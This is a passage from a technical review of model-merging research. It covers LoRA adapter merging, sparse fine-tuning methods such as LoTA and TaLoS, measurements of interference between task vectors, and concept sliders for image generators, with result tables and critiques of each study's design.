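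The second cause is probably the main one. Alipour and Amiri merged the $B$ matrices and the $A$ matrices separately and then multiplied the results, because storing the sum of the products takes much more space. Merging the factors separately adds unintended cross terms. This is especially harmful after truncation, because the order and signs of singular vectors in one model are unrelated to those in another. LoRA adapters can at least start from the same values. The scores also hardly change between rank 16 and rank 128, as expected if the rank limit were not the problem.

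The LoRA models were poorly trained as well. On QNLI, a two-way question-answering task, they scored 60% to 62%, compared with about 92% for the truncated full updates, so the experiment can't show whether LoRA training produces worse updates for merging than truncation does. Adding the products instead of the factors would make it a good test.

Alipour and Amiri compress the collection of adapters instead of merging them into one model that can do every task. For each position in the factors, they store a few shared vectors and the coefficients needed to approximately rebuild each adapter from them. With three shared vectors at rank 16, this takes 69% of the space of the original eight adapters. The average score was 72.2 for truncated updates and 58.6 for LoRA. The method worked better for seven truncated ViT-B/32 models, with 85.1% accuracy compared with 87.2% for the originals. The user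 or another program must specify which task each input belongs to.

### Learning a weight for each direction

Task arithmetic usually multiplies all the updates by the same coefficient. Jeong, Lee and Yoon (2026), in *Preference-Aligned LoRA Merging*, argue that this is too coarse, because some directions within an adapter affect the loss far more than others. Their method, TARA, gives a separate weight $\phi_{ij}$ to each rank-1 component of each adapter:

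$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sum_j \phi_{ij}\, b_{ij} a_{ij}^\top,$$

where $b_{ij}$ is a column of adapter $i$'s matrix $B$ and $a_{ij}^\top$ is the matching row of $A$. A second version first finds shared output directions with the same decomposition as KnOTS and learns weights for those. TARA learns the weights from unlabelled inputs by making the merged model's predictions more confident. A developer can also specify how important each task is. When Jeong and colleagues varied the relative importance of traffic signs and house numbers, accuracy shifted smoothly from one to the other.

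On the ViT-B/32 adapters from the KnOTS experiments, the first version of TARA had a normalized accuracy of 74.0% and the second 76.3%. AdaMerging, an earlier method that also learns from unlabelled inputs but uses coarser weights, scored 70.0%. The four-point gap between AdaMerging and the first version suggests that separate weights for each direction help, although the two methods also combine the tasks' losses differently. TARA needs up to 500 training steps and data from each task, whereas KnOTS and Core Space use data only to choose coefficients.

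Jeong and colleagues also argue that combining whole updates loses many of the adapters' independent directions. They put all the rank-1 components into one collection and the complete updates into another, and the collection of complete updates had a much lower effective rank. But that collection contains only one vector per task, so with eight adapters its effective rank can't exceed 8. Part of the difference therefore comes from how they set up the comparison.

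The language results depend heavily on how the adapters were trained. Jeong and colleagues merged Llama-3-8B adapters for the same six tasks and at the same rank as in the KnOTS experiments, but from different training runs. Their separate models were nearly as accurate, with an average of 90.2% compared with 92.9% for KnOTS. But plain addition had a normalized accuracy of only 74.6%, compared with 90.2% in the KnOTS experiments. This difference of more than 15 points is far larger than the gain from any of the better merging methods in either study. TARA raised the average to 80.3%, but its normalized accuracy on MNLI was only 46.8%, compared with 67.3% for plain addition.

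### Separating the possible causes

The studies vary different parts of the process, and several change more than one thing at once.

| Comparison | What it tests | What else may affect the result |
|---|---|---|
| KnOTS and TIES at ranks 4 to 768 | Whether the benefit of KnOTS depends on low rank | Every model uses LoRA, only in the attention layers |
| Core Space, KnOTS and full matrices | The coordinates used for merging | Nothing in the training, since the adapters are identical |
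| 2 to 2,048 training steps | Training length | Update size, and in the vision models the timing of changes in the learning rate |
| LoRA ranks 16 to 256 at each training length | Rank | The constant $\alpha/r$, and possibly update size |
| Full fine-tuning and LoRA with early stopping | LoRA as a whole, at equal single-task accuracy | Rank, learning rate, number of steps and update size |
| LoRA and truncated full updates | How training produces a low-rank update | Single-task accuracy, and cross terms from merging the factors |
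| TARA and AdaMerging | Separate weights for each direction | How the methods combine the tasks' losses |

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the learning rate. Horoi and colleagues used a rate ten times as high for LoRA as for full fine-tuning in the vision models and five times as high in T5. Higher rates are reasonable for learning each task, but Shuttleworth and colleagues found that they produce more intruder dimensions, which suggests that the resulting updates could merge badly. The comparisons don't isolate the effect of update size either, because choosing a new coefficient corrects for the overall length of the updates but not for differences in length between tasks or layers.

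A cleaner experiment would truncate well-trained full updates to rank 16 and merge them by adding the products of their low-rank factors. It would then compare the result with merges of the original full updates and of LoRA models with equal single-task accuracy. If the truncated updates merged as well as the originals, the problem would have to be how LoRA training arrives at its updates, not their low rank. Repeating the LoRA runs at several learning rates, and rescaling the updates to equal norm before merging, would then separate two of the remaining explanations.

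## Experiments with sparse weight changes

LoRA changes nearly every entry of the matrices it adapts, so two LoRA updates to the same matrix change nearly all the same positions. Sparse fine-tuning leaves most weights unchanged, and some sparse updates combine better than full ones. Changing different weights for each task may reduce interference, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the most successful sparse method often selects largely the same weights for every task.

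### How often two masks overlap

The density of a mask is the share of weights that it allows training to change. Suppose that two tasks each have a mask with a density of 1%. If the masks are independent, the chance that both select a given weight is

$$0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001,$$

so they share 0.01% of all weights. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, each mask selects about 167,800 entries, and about 1,680 of these are in both.

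The overlap grows with density and with the number of tasks. With eight independent masks at 1% density, about 7% of the weights in any one mask also appear in at least one other. At 10%, a common density in the experiments below, 52% do.

Masks with no overlap make two task vectors exactly perpendicular, but the updates can still interfere. Consider a network with one weight in each of two layers, $f(x) = w_2w_1x$, where both weights start at 1. Task 1 raises only $w_1$ to 1.5 and task 2 raises only $w_2$ to 1.5. Either update alone gives $1.5x$, but together they give $2.25x$, which is wrong for both tasks. If the changes are $a$ and $b$, the combined model multiplies its input by

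$$(w_1 + a)(w_2 + b) = w_1w_2 + aw_2 + bw_1 + ab.$$

The term $ab$ appears because the later layer amplifies a change made in the earlier one. The term $bw_1$ is the effect of task 2's update alone, and it also changes the output for task 1's inputs. Separating the positions does not remove either term.

### Adding a language and a task

In 2021, Ansell and colleagues used their sparse vectors to help multilingual models do a task in languages for which they had no labelled examples. For each language, they trained a vector $\phi_L$ on ordinary text, and for each task a vector $\phi_T$ on labelled English examples. They temporarily added the English language vector while training $\phi_T$, so that the task vector would not have to include knowledge of English. The final model has the weights

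$$\theta + \phi_T + \phi_L.$$

Both masks select the weights that changed most in a first full training run. The main comparison was with MAD-X, which stacks a bottleneck adapter for the task on top of one for the language. The table gives average scores over the target languages. The parsing score is the share of words that the model attaches to the right word in the sentence.

| Method | Parts of speech | Parsing | Finding names (F1) | Inference between sentences |
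|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, largest changes | 71.1 | 57.1 | 71.7 | 51.4 |
| Sparse, random weights | 69.2 | 54.3 | | |
| MAD-X adapters | 68.6 | 54.6 | 69.9 | 49.5 |
| Sparse task vector without a language vector | 51.3 | 39.1 | 55.3 | 39.9 |

Adding the language vector improved the scores by 11 to 20 points, and the sparse vectors beat MAD-X by about 2 points on each task. Random masks of this size overlap little, yet they did worse than masks based on the largest changes, so the choice of weights matters as well as the amount of overlap.

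Ansell and colleagues also varied the density of both vectors from 5% to 100%. Performance on parsing and named entity recognition fell markedly above about 30%. They suspect that overlapping updates interfere with each other, but note that overfitting could also explain the decline, since denser updates can memorize more of the training data. Comparing disjoint masks with identical masks of the same density would help separate the two explanations.

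### Lottery Ticket Adaptation

*Lottery Ticket Adaptation* (Panda, Isik and colleagues, 2024) applied nearly the same procedure to Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Its method, LoTA, starts with a full fine-tuning run, which can last as little as one step, and then trains only the 10% of weights that changed most.

One experiment tested how well Mistral followed instructions by measuring how often GPT-4 preferred Mistral's reply to GPT-4's own. LoTA and full fine-tuning both scored 19.0%, and LoRA scored 15.3%. Further training on a mix of other tasks then reduced the score to 0.5% with full fine-tuning but only to 15.9% with LoTA. Sparse training evidently protected most of what the model had learned earlier. However, the experiment trained the model on tasks in sequence, so it didn't test adding updates that all start from the same base model.

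The gain from merging was much smaller. When Panda and colleagues merged an instruction-following model with a mathematics model, the average score was 38.5% with LoTA and 36.7% with full fine-tuning.

LoTTO, a version of LoTA for sequential training, prevents later tasks from changing weights that earlier tasks used. It has room for 100 tasks if each uses 1% of the weights, but only ten at LoTA's usual density of 10%. Outputs on earlier tasks can still change, because a new task may change other layers that process the same inputs.

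### How TaLoS selects weights

*Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* introduced TaLoS, a method that trains the weights with the least influence on the base model's output. This is almost the opposite of LoTA's rule, which is to train the weights that a task changes most.

To score the weights, TaLoS runs examples $x_i$ from the task through the base model and draws an answer $y$ from the model's own predicted probabilities. It then computes how quickly the logarithm of that answer's probability changes with each weight $\theta_j$. The weight's sensitivity is the average of the squared result:

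$$s_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta_0}(y|x_i)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_{\theta_0}(y|x_i)}{\partial \theta_j}\right)^2\right].$$

For example, a weight with derivatives of 0.1 and −0.3 on two examples has a score of 0.05, and one with derivatives of 2 and 1 has a score of 2.5. TaLoS would freeze the second weight before the first. It narrows the selection over several rounds, which usually take about 40 batches in total, and then fine-tunes only the weights with the lowest scores. Training 1% to 10% of the weights gave the best results.

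The reasoning starts from the linear approximation of a network, where the vector for task $t$ leaves another task alone if

$$\tau_t^\top\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0) = 0$$

for every input $x$ from that other task. A developer usually has no data from the other tasks and can't check this condition. TaLoS gets around the problem if weights with little influence on one task also have little influence on the others, because every product in the sum is then small.

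The researchers tested this by using one task's data to find the 10% of weights with the lowest sensitivity and setting them to zero. Accuracy on all the tasks stayed about the same. They also measured how much the masks, or sets of selected weights, overlapped between tasks by dividing the number of positions in both masks by the number in either. For the smallest CLIP model, ViT-B/32, this ratio was above 0.7, so two masks shared more than 80% of their positions. Independent masks of the same density would have a ratio of about 0.05. In T5-Small the ratio was 0.3 to 0.5, and larger models of both kinds had more overlap.

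Each of these weights has little influence on its own task too. According to the paper, they can still learn the task because many small effects can add up. Suppose 10,000 weights each change the output by 0.0001. If training makes all these effects point the same way on its own task, the total is 1. If their signs are unrelated on another task, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically around 0.01. The paper proves only an upper limit on the total effect. That limit also applies to the task's own inputs, so it doesn't prove that the update affects its own task more than others.

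Training these weights also makes the network behave more linearly. Low sensitivity tends to go with low curvature, so the gradient changes little as the weights move. To check this, the researchers applied each finished task vector to the linear approximation of the network. Accuracy was close to the ordinary network's on most image tasks, but not on traffic signs, handwritten digits or house numbers. LoTA didn't consistently show this behaviour, so sparsity alone doesn't seem to produce it.

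### Results and cost of TaLoS

The next two tables compare TaLoS with other methods on eight image tasks for the CLIP models (ViT) and seven language tasks for T5. The first shows average accuracy in percent after addition.

| Model | Base model | Full fine-tuning | Linearized | L-LoRA | LoTA | TaLoS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 47.7 | 71.3 | 76.7 | 78.0 | 64.9 | 79.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 55.8 | 72.9 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 79.1 | 82.6 |
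| ViT-L/14 | 65.5 | 86.1 | 88.3 | 87.8 | 87.7 | 88.4 |
| T5-Small | 55.7 | 65.0 | 64.1 | 60.3 | 64.2 | 65.0 |
| T5-Base | 53.5 | 74.2 | 74.7 | 68.8 | 74.3 | 75.9 |
| T5-Large | 51.7 | 75.4 | 69.4 | 72.1 | 75.8 | 79.1 |

TaLoS matched or beat every other method on all six models. It beat full fine-tuning by 8 to 10 points on the two smaller vision models, but by less than 4 points on the others. LoTA did worse than full fine-tuning on ViT-B/32, so sparse updates aren't always easier to combine.

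Subtraction should lower accuracy on the target task.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | Linearized | L-LoRA | LoTA | TaLoS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 24.0 | 11.2 | 17.3 | 21.1 | 11.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 19.3 | 17.8 | 10.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | 20.6 | 10.9 | 19.4 | 22.1 | 10.7 |
| T5-Small | 43.1 | 44.5 | 55.3 | 54.7 | 39.6 |
| T5-Base | 40.1 | 40.2 | 51.3 | 40.5 | 38.5 |
| T5-Large | 41.5 | 41.4 | 48.4 | 44.3 | 37.2 |

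In the vision models, TaLoS left about half as much target-task accuracy as full fine-tuning and about as much as linearized fine-tuning. It lowered accuracy on ImageNet, the control task, by only 2 to 3 points.

The T5 subtraction results are harder to interpret. The base models scored about 45% on the control task, a yes-or-no task called RTE. That is worse than guessing, so the control would not reveal much damage. Most of the target tasks also have only two possible answers, and the base models' scores of 52% to 56% left little ability to remove.

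The coefficient search may also have favoured the sparse methods. Because sparse task vectors are shorter, the researchers allowed larger coefficients for them, up to 10 at a density of 10%, but searched only up to 1 for L-LoRA. If L-LoRA's vectors were also short, this limit could explain why subtracting them hardly affected T5-Small. The comparison doesn't include ordinary LoRA.

Training with TaLoS took little compute because its masks mostly select weights in the query and key matrices, so the computer can skip much of the work for the other matrices. The table gives the total time for ViT-L/14, including selecting the weights.

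| Method | Training time, ViT-L/14 | Peak memory, ViT-L/14 | Peak memory, T5-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 41 min | 18.6 GiB | 30.0 GiB |
| Linearized | 55 min | 21.3 GiB | 35.1 GiB |
| L-LoRA | 18 min | 9.7 GiB | 18.2 GiB |
| LoTA | 44 min | 15.4 GiB | 32.1 GiB |
| TaLoS | 12 min | 7.8 GiB | 12.1 GiB |

### Pruning after training

TIES and DARE also produce sparse task vectors, but by deleting entries from finished updates. The remaining weights were trained together with the deleted changes and can't adjust to their absence. Suppose a task requires the sum of two weights to rise by 1. Full fine-tuning might raise each by 0.5, and deleting one change would leave only half of the required increase. If a mask freezes one weight before training, training can raise the other by the full amount.

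In the TaLoS experiments, pruning updates after training had mixed results. TIES raised accuracy after addition from 71.3% to 74.8% in ViT-B/32 but lowered it from 74.2% to 70.7% in T5-Base. DARE changed the result by at most about one point in any model. LoTA, which selects its weights before the final training, beat TIES in four of the six models but scored 10 points lower in ViT-B/32.

TaLoS became less accurate when the researchers added the step from TIES that resolves sign conflicts. Accuracy fell from 79.7% to 78.2% in ViT-B/32 and from 65.0% to 54.5% in T5-Small. TaLoS masks overlap heavily, so different tasks often change the same weight in opposite directions. Those changes seem to be useful, and discarding the ones with the losing sign does more harm than letting them partly cancel.

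### Training only the attention matrices

A much simpler mask can give similar results. In *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only*, Jin, Hou and colleagues (2024) trained only the query, key, value and output matrices of each attention module. This trains 29% of the parameters of Flan-T5-base, so it is not very sparse, and every task changes the same matrices. The table gives average percent accuracy after adding eight image tasks.

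| CLIP model | Full fine-tuning | Linearized | Attention only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 70.0 | 76.3 | 78.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.8 | 79.0 | 80.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | 84.4 | 85.5 | 87.9 |

Attention-only tuning improved on full fine-tuning by 8.4 points in ViT-B/32, the same gain as TaLoS achieved in its own experiments. The gain was larger for TaLoS in ViT-B/16 and for attention-only tuning in ViT-L/14. For these image tasks, scoring individual weights may therefore have little advantage over choosing sensible matrices to tune. On seven language tasks with Flan-T5-base, the attention-only model averaged about 85% after task-vector addition, compared with 73% for full fine-tuning and 78% for linearized fine-tuning.

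Jin and colleagues attribute the improvement to the attention matrices, which behave more linearly during fine-tuning than the network as a whole. Another of their experiments makes this explanation less certain. When they trained the weights and biases of both the attention and feed-forward parts of ViT-B/32, accuracy after addition was 77.8%, only 0.6 points lower than with attention weights alone. This was still almost 8 points better than full fine-tuning, even though most of the network was trained. Much of the benefit may therefore come from freezing smaller parts, such as the embeddings and layer normalization. Freezing only those parts would test this directly.

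These results also help narrow down why LoRA adapters merge poorly. The rank-16 adapters in the KnOTS experiments also changed only attention matrices, but their normalized accuracy after plain addition in ViT-B/32 was about 64%, compared with 87% for attention-only tuning. So restricting training to attention doesn't by itself make updates hard to add. The low-rank form and the way the adapters were trained are more likely causes.

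## Measurements of interference in model outputs

A merged model may have low accuracy because the updates interact, because each one has side effects on the other tasks, or because a small coefficient weakened them all, so accuracy alone doesn't show how the updates affected each other. In *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, Zhu, Li and Cai (2026) isolate the interaction by comparing a merged model's outputs with those predicted from each update's separate effect. Most of their experiments use LoRA, but they repeated the main one with full fine-tuning.

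### The interaction ratio

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. For one prompt, let $\ell_0$ be the base model's logits, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ the logits after adding one task vector or the other, and $\ell_{12}$ the logits after adding both. If the updates do not interact, their effects on the logits add up, and $\ell_{12}$ equals

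$$\ell_{\text{add}} = \ell_1 + \ell_2 - \ell_0.$$

For example, if a token has a logit of 1 in the base model, 3 with one update and 2 with the other, the prediction for both together is 4. In terms of probabilities, the same rule is

$$p_{\text{add}} \propto \frac{p_1\,p_2}{p_0}.$$

Suppose the model chooses between two tokens. The base model gives each a probability of 50%, and either update alone raises the first token's probability to 80%. The rule gives 0.8 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.28 for the first token and 0.2 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.08 for the second. Rescaling these values to sum to 1 gives the first token a predicted probability of 94%.

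Zhu and colleagues measure the gap between two sets of probabilities with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 for identical sets and about 0.69 for sets that have nothing in common. The interaction ratio is the average gap between the merged model and the additive prediction, divided by the average gap between the merged model and the base model:

$$R = \frac{\text{mean}\;\text{JSD}(p_{12},\, p_{\text{add}})}{\text{mean}\;\text{JSD}(p_{12},\, p_0)}.$$

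Both averages cover 60 prompts and a grid of two coefficients, each ranging from 0 to 1.2 in steps of 0.2. The grid points where one coefficient is 0 give the separate effect of each update, which leaves 36 points where both updates are active.

The ratio does not capture every failure of weight disentanglement. If a safety update changes a model's answers to coding questions by the same amount whether or not a code update is present, the safety update has a side effect and the model is not disentangled, but $R$ is 0 because the two updates' effects are additive. The ratio has the advantage of still making sense when both updates should affect the same answer.

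### Pairs of tasks and kinds of prompts

Zhu and colleagues trained rank-16 LoRA adapters on the attention and feed-forward matrices of Qwen2.5 base models, with 3,000 examples per task and three random seeds. They folded each adapter into the weights before computing its task vector, so their merges add the products of the low-rank matrices and contain no cross terms. They also rescaled the task vectors within each set of models to a common length, because a short vector can seem harmless only because it changes the model little.

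The main comparison is between two merges of the same code adapter, one with a safety adapter and one with a mathematics adapter. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the ratio on code prompts was 8.5% for code and safety and 2.5% for code and mathematics, a difference of 6.0 percentage points. On mathematics prompts, the ratios were 3.0% and 2.9%. The table gives this difference in points for every model. A blank means the experiment did not include those prompts.

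| Prompts | Qwen 0.5B, LoRA | Qwen 0.5B, full fine-tuning | Qwen 1.5B, LoRA | Qwen 7B, LoRA | Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.5 | | 0.1 | 2.0 | |
| Code | 6.2 | 4.4 | 6.0 | 9.5 | 4.9 |
| Instructions | 5.3 | 3.0 | 7.6 | 10.6 | 5.3 |
| Safety | 5.5 | | 2.0 | 3.9 | |

On code and instruction prompts, the difference was positive for all three seeds in every model. With only three seeds, however, all would be positive one time in eight even if the sign were random.

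The same merged model can therefore show clear interference between its two adapters on one kind of prompt and hardly any on another, so a test on mathematics problems could miss interference that affects code.

Zhu and colleagues also predicted the pattern for two new tasks, summarization and English-to-French translation, before training adapters for them. They expected both tasks to interact strongly with safety and general instructions, moderately with code and weakly with mathematics. Averaged over six kinds of prompts, each of the four "strong" pairs interacted more than both "weak" pairs, although the smallest difference was 9.4% against 8.5%.

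This evidence is encouraging but limited. There are only 12 distinct ways to assign the predicted labels to the tasks, so even a perfect result has a p-value of 1/12 (0.083). The finer predictions were less accurate. The "strong" pairs had higher ratios than the "moderate" ones in only five of eight comparisons. On code prompts alone, only four of the eight original comparisons came out as predicted, and on mathematics prompts alone, only three did.

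### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

At 0.5 billion parameters, the difference between the two merges was smaller with full fine-tuning than with LoRA. On code prompts it was 4.4 points (95% interval 2.6 to 6.3) with full fine-tuning and 6.2 points (3.1 to 9.0) with LoRA. On instruction prompts it was 3.0 points (2.4 to 3.5) with full fine-tuning and 5.3 points (3.7 to 6.7) with LoRA.

The low-rank form of LoRA can't be the only cause of the interaction, since full updates show the same pattern. Whether LoRA updates interfere more than full updates is much less clear, because the figures give only the difference in interaction between two pairs, not the amount for either pair. If the ratios were 10% and 4% with one method (a difference of 6 points) and 25% and 21% with the other (4 points), the second method would have the smaller difference but far more interference.

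The training setup could also explain the gap between the methods. Zhu and colleagues matched the lengths of the task vectors within each set of models, but not between LoRA and full fine-tuning. They used a learning rate ten times as high for LoRA, which is normal practice, but did not check that the two methods had learned the tasks equally well. The comparison covers only three tasks and the smallest model. The gap could change with model size, since the LoRA differences on code and instruction prompts were larger at 7 billion parameters than at 0.5 billion.

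### A random direction and a repeated task

Zhu and colleagues measured two extreme cases as reference points for the ratio, using the code adapters in the 1.5B model. When they paired a code vector with a random vector of the same length, the ratio was only 0.1% to 0.5%, so an update's length alone does not make it interact with another update.

At the other extreme, they paired two code vectors from different training seeds. They had expected almost no interaction, but the ratio on code prompts was 9.3%, higher than for the pair of code and safety vectors. Adding two updates for the same task pushes the model nearly twice as far towards the same behaviour, but the output doesn't keep changing at the same rate.

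A high ratio can therefore be harmless. In the two-token example, suppose the merged model gives the favoured token 80% probability, the same as either update does alone. The additive prediction was 94%, so $R$ is about 0.46, but the merged model is as good as the models it came from.

### The effect of the prompt format

All the adapters were trained on examples in the Alpaca template, which places fixed text around an instruction and its response. Zhu and colleagues tested the same 1.5B merged models on 60 coding problems from public benchmarks, presented in three formats. The table shows the difference between the code-and-safety and code-and-mathematics merges.

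| Format of the same 60 problems | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 6.9 | 3.7 to 10.9 |
| Alpaca template, used in training | 0.3 | −0.2 to 0.9 |
| ChatML, a chat format not used in training | 12.5 | 7.7 to 20.9 |

The training template almost removed the difference. Zhu and colleagues had predicted that ChatML would do the same, but the result was the opposite, so the reduction does not come from chat-style formatting in general.

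A companion paper to *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026) concludes that the training template hides interference. Zhu shows that measured interference falls mainly because its denominator, the gap between the merged model and the base model, grows. The template increased this gap about 13-fold, from 0.025 to 0.32, while the interaction itself stayed the same or grew by up to 2.5 times. The larger gap is unsurprising, because both adapters were trained to respond in this format. Two other instruction templates gave similar results, but an unrelated opening text of the same length did not.

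The low ratio therefore shows that the interaction is a small part of what the adapters do when a prompt uses their training format, but not that the adapters interact less in absolute terms. A developer who expects users to write prompts in other formats should test those as well.

Even in the training template, the ratio rose from 0.003 to 0.82 when Zhu merged six adapters instead of two. This may help explain why two LoRA adapters often combine well in experiments while merges of six to eight lose much more accuracy.

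### From the first token to working programs

The ratio uses only the first token of the response, which may not represent the rest, so Zhu and colleagues repeated the measurement over whole reference answers. The difference between the merges was 3.7 points for code and 1.9 for mathematics, and both intervals excluded zero. Measuring only the first token therefore partly explains the near-zero result on mathematics prompts.

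They also had the models write programs for 164 problems from HumanEval+ and 378 from MBPP+, and counted how many passed the tests on the first attempt. If $S$ is the percentage solved, the interaction is

$$\left|S_{12} - S_1 - S_2 + S_0\right|.$$

It was 4.1 points larger for code and safety on HumanEval+, with an interval from −2.4 to 12.6. The difference was close to zero on MBPP+, with an interval from −2.7 to 2.4. The HumanEval+ result is compatible with no effect and with a fairly large one, so it neither confirms nor refutes the measurement on first tokens. The results for the safety adapters also don't show whether the models behaved safely, because Zhu and colleagues did not test whether any model complied with harmful requests.

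### Interaction and failed merges

Zhu tested whether interaction causes a merge to fail. He added six LoRA adapters to the 1.5B model with a coefficient of 1.5, which lowered the average score on a coding test from about 0.91 to 0.42. He then subtracted the interaction from the merged model's activations, leaving only the sum of the adapters' separate effects. The coding score did not improve, even when he removed the interaction throughout the response.

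The damage in this case came from the separate effects themselves. Six adapters at high strength each push the model's activations in their own direction, and the total can be harmful even if the effects add up perfectly. This fits the theory, in which linearity alone doesn't guarantee that task arithmetic works.

Zhu also compared four merging methods on the same adapters. The table gives each method's coding score, interaction ratio and average distance between the merged model's activations and those of the single-task models. Trimming alone means stopping after the first step of TIES.

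| Method | Coding score | Interaction ratio | Distance in activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIES | 0.84 | 0.93 | 26.7 |
| Trimming alone | 0.73 | 0.77 | 31.2 |
| Plain addition | 0.42 | 0.64 | 38.1 |
| DARE | 0.18 | 0.68 | 44.7 |

TIES had the best coding score but also the highest interaction ratio. The ratio was high partly because the additive prediction makes little sense for a method that doesn't simply add task vectors. When Zhu used the same prediction for all four methods, their ratios differed by at most 0.015. Ranking the methods by distance in activations gave the right order, both here and in a 7B model tested on mathematics and coding benchmarks.

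These results don't show that TIES is the best way to merge LoRA adapters, because all four methods used the same unusually high coefficient of 1.5. TIES makes the combined update much shorter than plain addition does, so a lower coefficient might have prevented much of the damage from plain addition. The base model also scored 0.96 on the coding test, higher than the separate code adapters, so the test can detect a merge that breaks the model but not one that loses a newly learned skill.

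### Angles between updates as a predictor

Many merging methods assume that updates interfere with each other when they point in similar directions but not when they are perpendicular. If this is true, a developer could predict interference from the weights without running the models. *PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha et al., 2026) tested this assumption with DoRA, a variant of LoRA that separates the direction of an update from its length.

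Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues trained adapters for different topics in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and merged two or three at a time. They compared the plain average of the updates with a method that averages the directions and lengths separately. The two methods scored almost the same, about 0.5% correct with Llama and 1.2% with Mistral. They conclude that the angles between updates only weakly predict how well adapters combine, and that the interference probably arises in the network's nonlinear processing.

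That conclusion may be right, but this experiment is weak evidence for it because both methods failed too badly for a comparison to reveal much. Llama without a topic adapter scored about 0.7% on the three topics with a reported baseline, so the merged models had apparently lost whatever the adapters had learned.

If two updates have the same length, both methods merge them into an update with the same direction, whatever the angle between them, and only the length of the result differs. The average cosine similarity between the Llama adapters was 0.147, and at that value averaging directions and lengths separately gives an update about 1.3 times as long as the other method does. The comparison was therefore largely a test of the scaling coefficient, although the adapters' lengths varied, which would have made the directions differ somewhat.

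Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.147 between the updates, which corresponds to an angle of about 82 degrees. This contradicts their explanation that the scores were identical because the updates were nearly collinear, or pointed in almost the same direction.

Other evidence supports the conclusion better. Across nine pairs of tasks, Zhu found that cosine similarity had a rank correlation of only 0.25 with the measured interaction ratios. The size of the interaction in the model's activations had a correlation of about 0.65, though neither figure is precise with so few pairs. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025) forced LoRA updates to be exactly perpendicular during merging and found that this alone did not keep their meanings separate.

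LoRA's random starting values help explain why the angle reveals so little. Early in training, an update can respond only to the few input directions in its random matrix $A$. Suppose that two adapters start from different random matrices and then receive exactly the same training signal. Their updates will have a cosine similarity of only about

$$\frac{r}{d_{\text{in}}},$$

where $r$ is the rank and $d_{\text{in}}$ the number of inputs to the matrix. For rank 16 and 4,096 inputs, this is 0.004. The updates are almost perpendicular even though they learned from identical signals.

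*Mostly Reading* (2026) uses this baseline for adapters that each learned a single document. Across 11,175 pairs, the average cosine was 0.0066, compared with a baseline of 0.0018. The updates were nearly perpendicular but more alike than identical training signals alone would make them, because training had moved their $A$ matrices towards shared input directions. A cosine near zero therefore doesn't show that two adapters learned different things.

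The experiments by Zhu and colleagues show the same problem. In the 1.5B model, the average cosine similarity between adapters trained on the same task was only 0.018 higher than between adapters trained on different tasks. Yet the two code adapters interacted more when merged than a code adapter and a safety adapter did. In the 0.5B model, updates for the same task were not detectably more similar than updates for different tasks, but the difference in interaction between the two merges was just as large.

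In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) took 64 public LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B and merged random groups of eight. In about two-thirds of the 25 groups, at least one task lost more than 30% of its original score, and only one group kept every task within 10%. They also merged models tuned on eight GLUE tasks. Four measures of conflict between the weights, including cosine similarity and the share of opposite signs, had little correlation with these losses, but differences between the models' internal activations correlated strongly with them. Some of the loss may come from averaging eight updates, which applies each at only an eighth of its strength, rather than from conflict.

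Weights may still contain useful information when researchers combine many measures. *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026) used 28 measures of weights and model behaviour to predict how well pairs of vision models would merge. On tasks not used to fit the predictor, the correlation between predicted and actual merging success was 0.45 to 0.70, depending on the model and the merging method, which accounts for roughly 20% to 50% of the variation. Gradient-based measures contributed most, while those based on effective rank added little.

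## Steering behaviour with adapters

Some traits, such as the formality of a model's writing, come in degrees. A user can strengthen, weaken or reverse such a trait by changing the scaling coefficient. Ideally, the trait changes steadily and nothing else changes, so an experiment has to measure side effects as well as the trait. Detoxifying GPT-2 was a test of this kind. Other experiments control the look of generated images, the style of a reply or a model's apparent personality.

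### Sliders for image generators

Text-to-image diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion start from random noise and remove a little of it at each of many steps, guided by a text prompt. In *Concept Sliders*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) trained LoRA adapters that each control one attribute of the image, such as a person's age or the weather.

A slider needs no training pictures if words can describe the attribute. For a noisy image $x$, the frozen model predicts the noise for a neutral prompt $c_t$ ("person") and for two opposite ones, $c_+$ ("old person") and $c_-$ ("young person"). The adapter then learns to change the neutral prediction to

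$$\epsilon(x, c_t) + \eta\big(\epsilon(x, c_+) - \epsilon(x, c_-)\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the change. With a single pair of prompts, ageing a person sometimes changed their race or gender too. Gandikota and colleagues therefore added up the differences over several pairs, each naming a race that should stay the same. After training, the user multiplies $\Delta W$ by any coefficient, including a negative one.

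The next table shows their results for the age slider over 2,500 images. Effect is the rise in a CLIP score for how well the picture matches the intended edit. Image change is the visible difference from the original picture, measured with LPIPS. Interference is the share of pictures in which race or gender changed.

| Version | Effect | Image change | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA slider | 3.93 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
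| Without the prompts that protect other attributes | 3.39 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Without the low-rank constraint | 3.18 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

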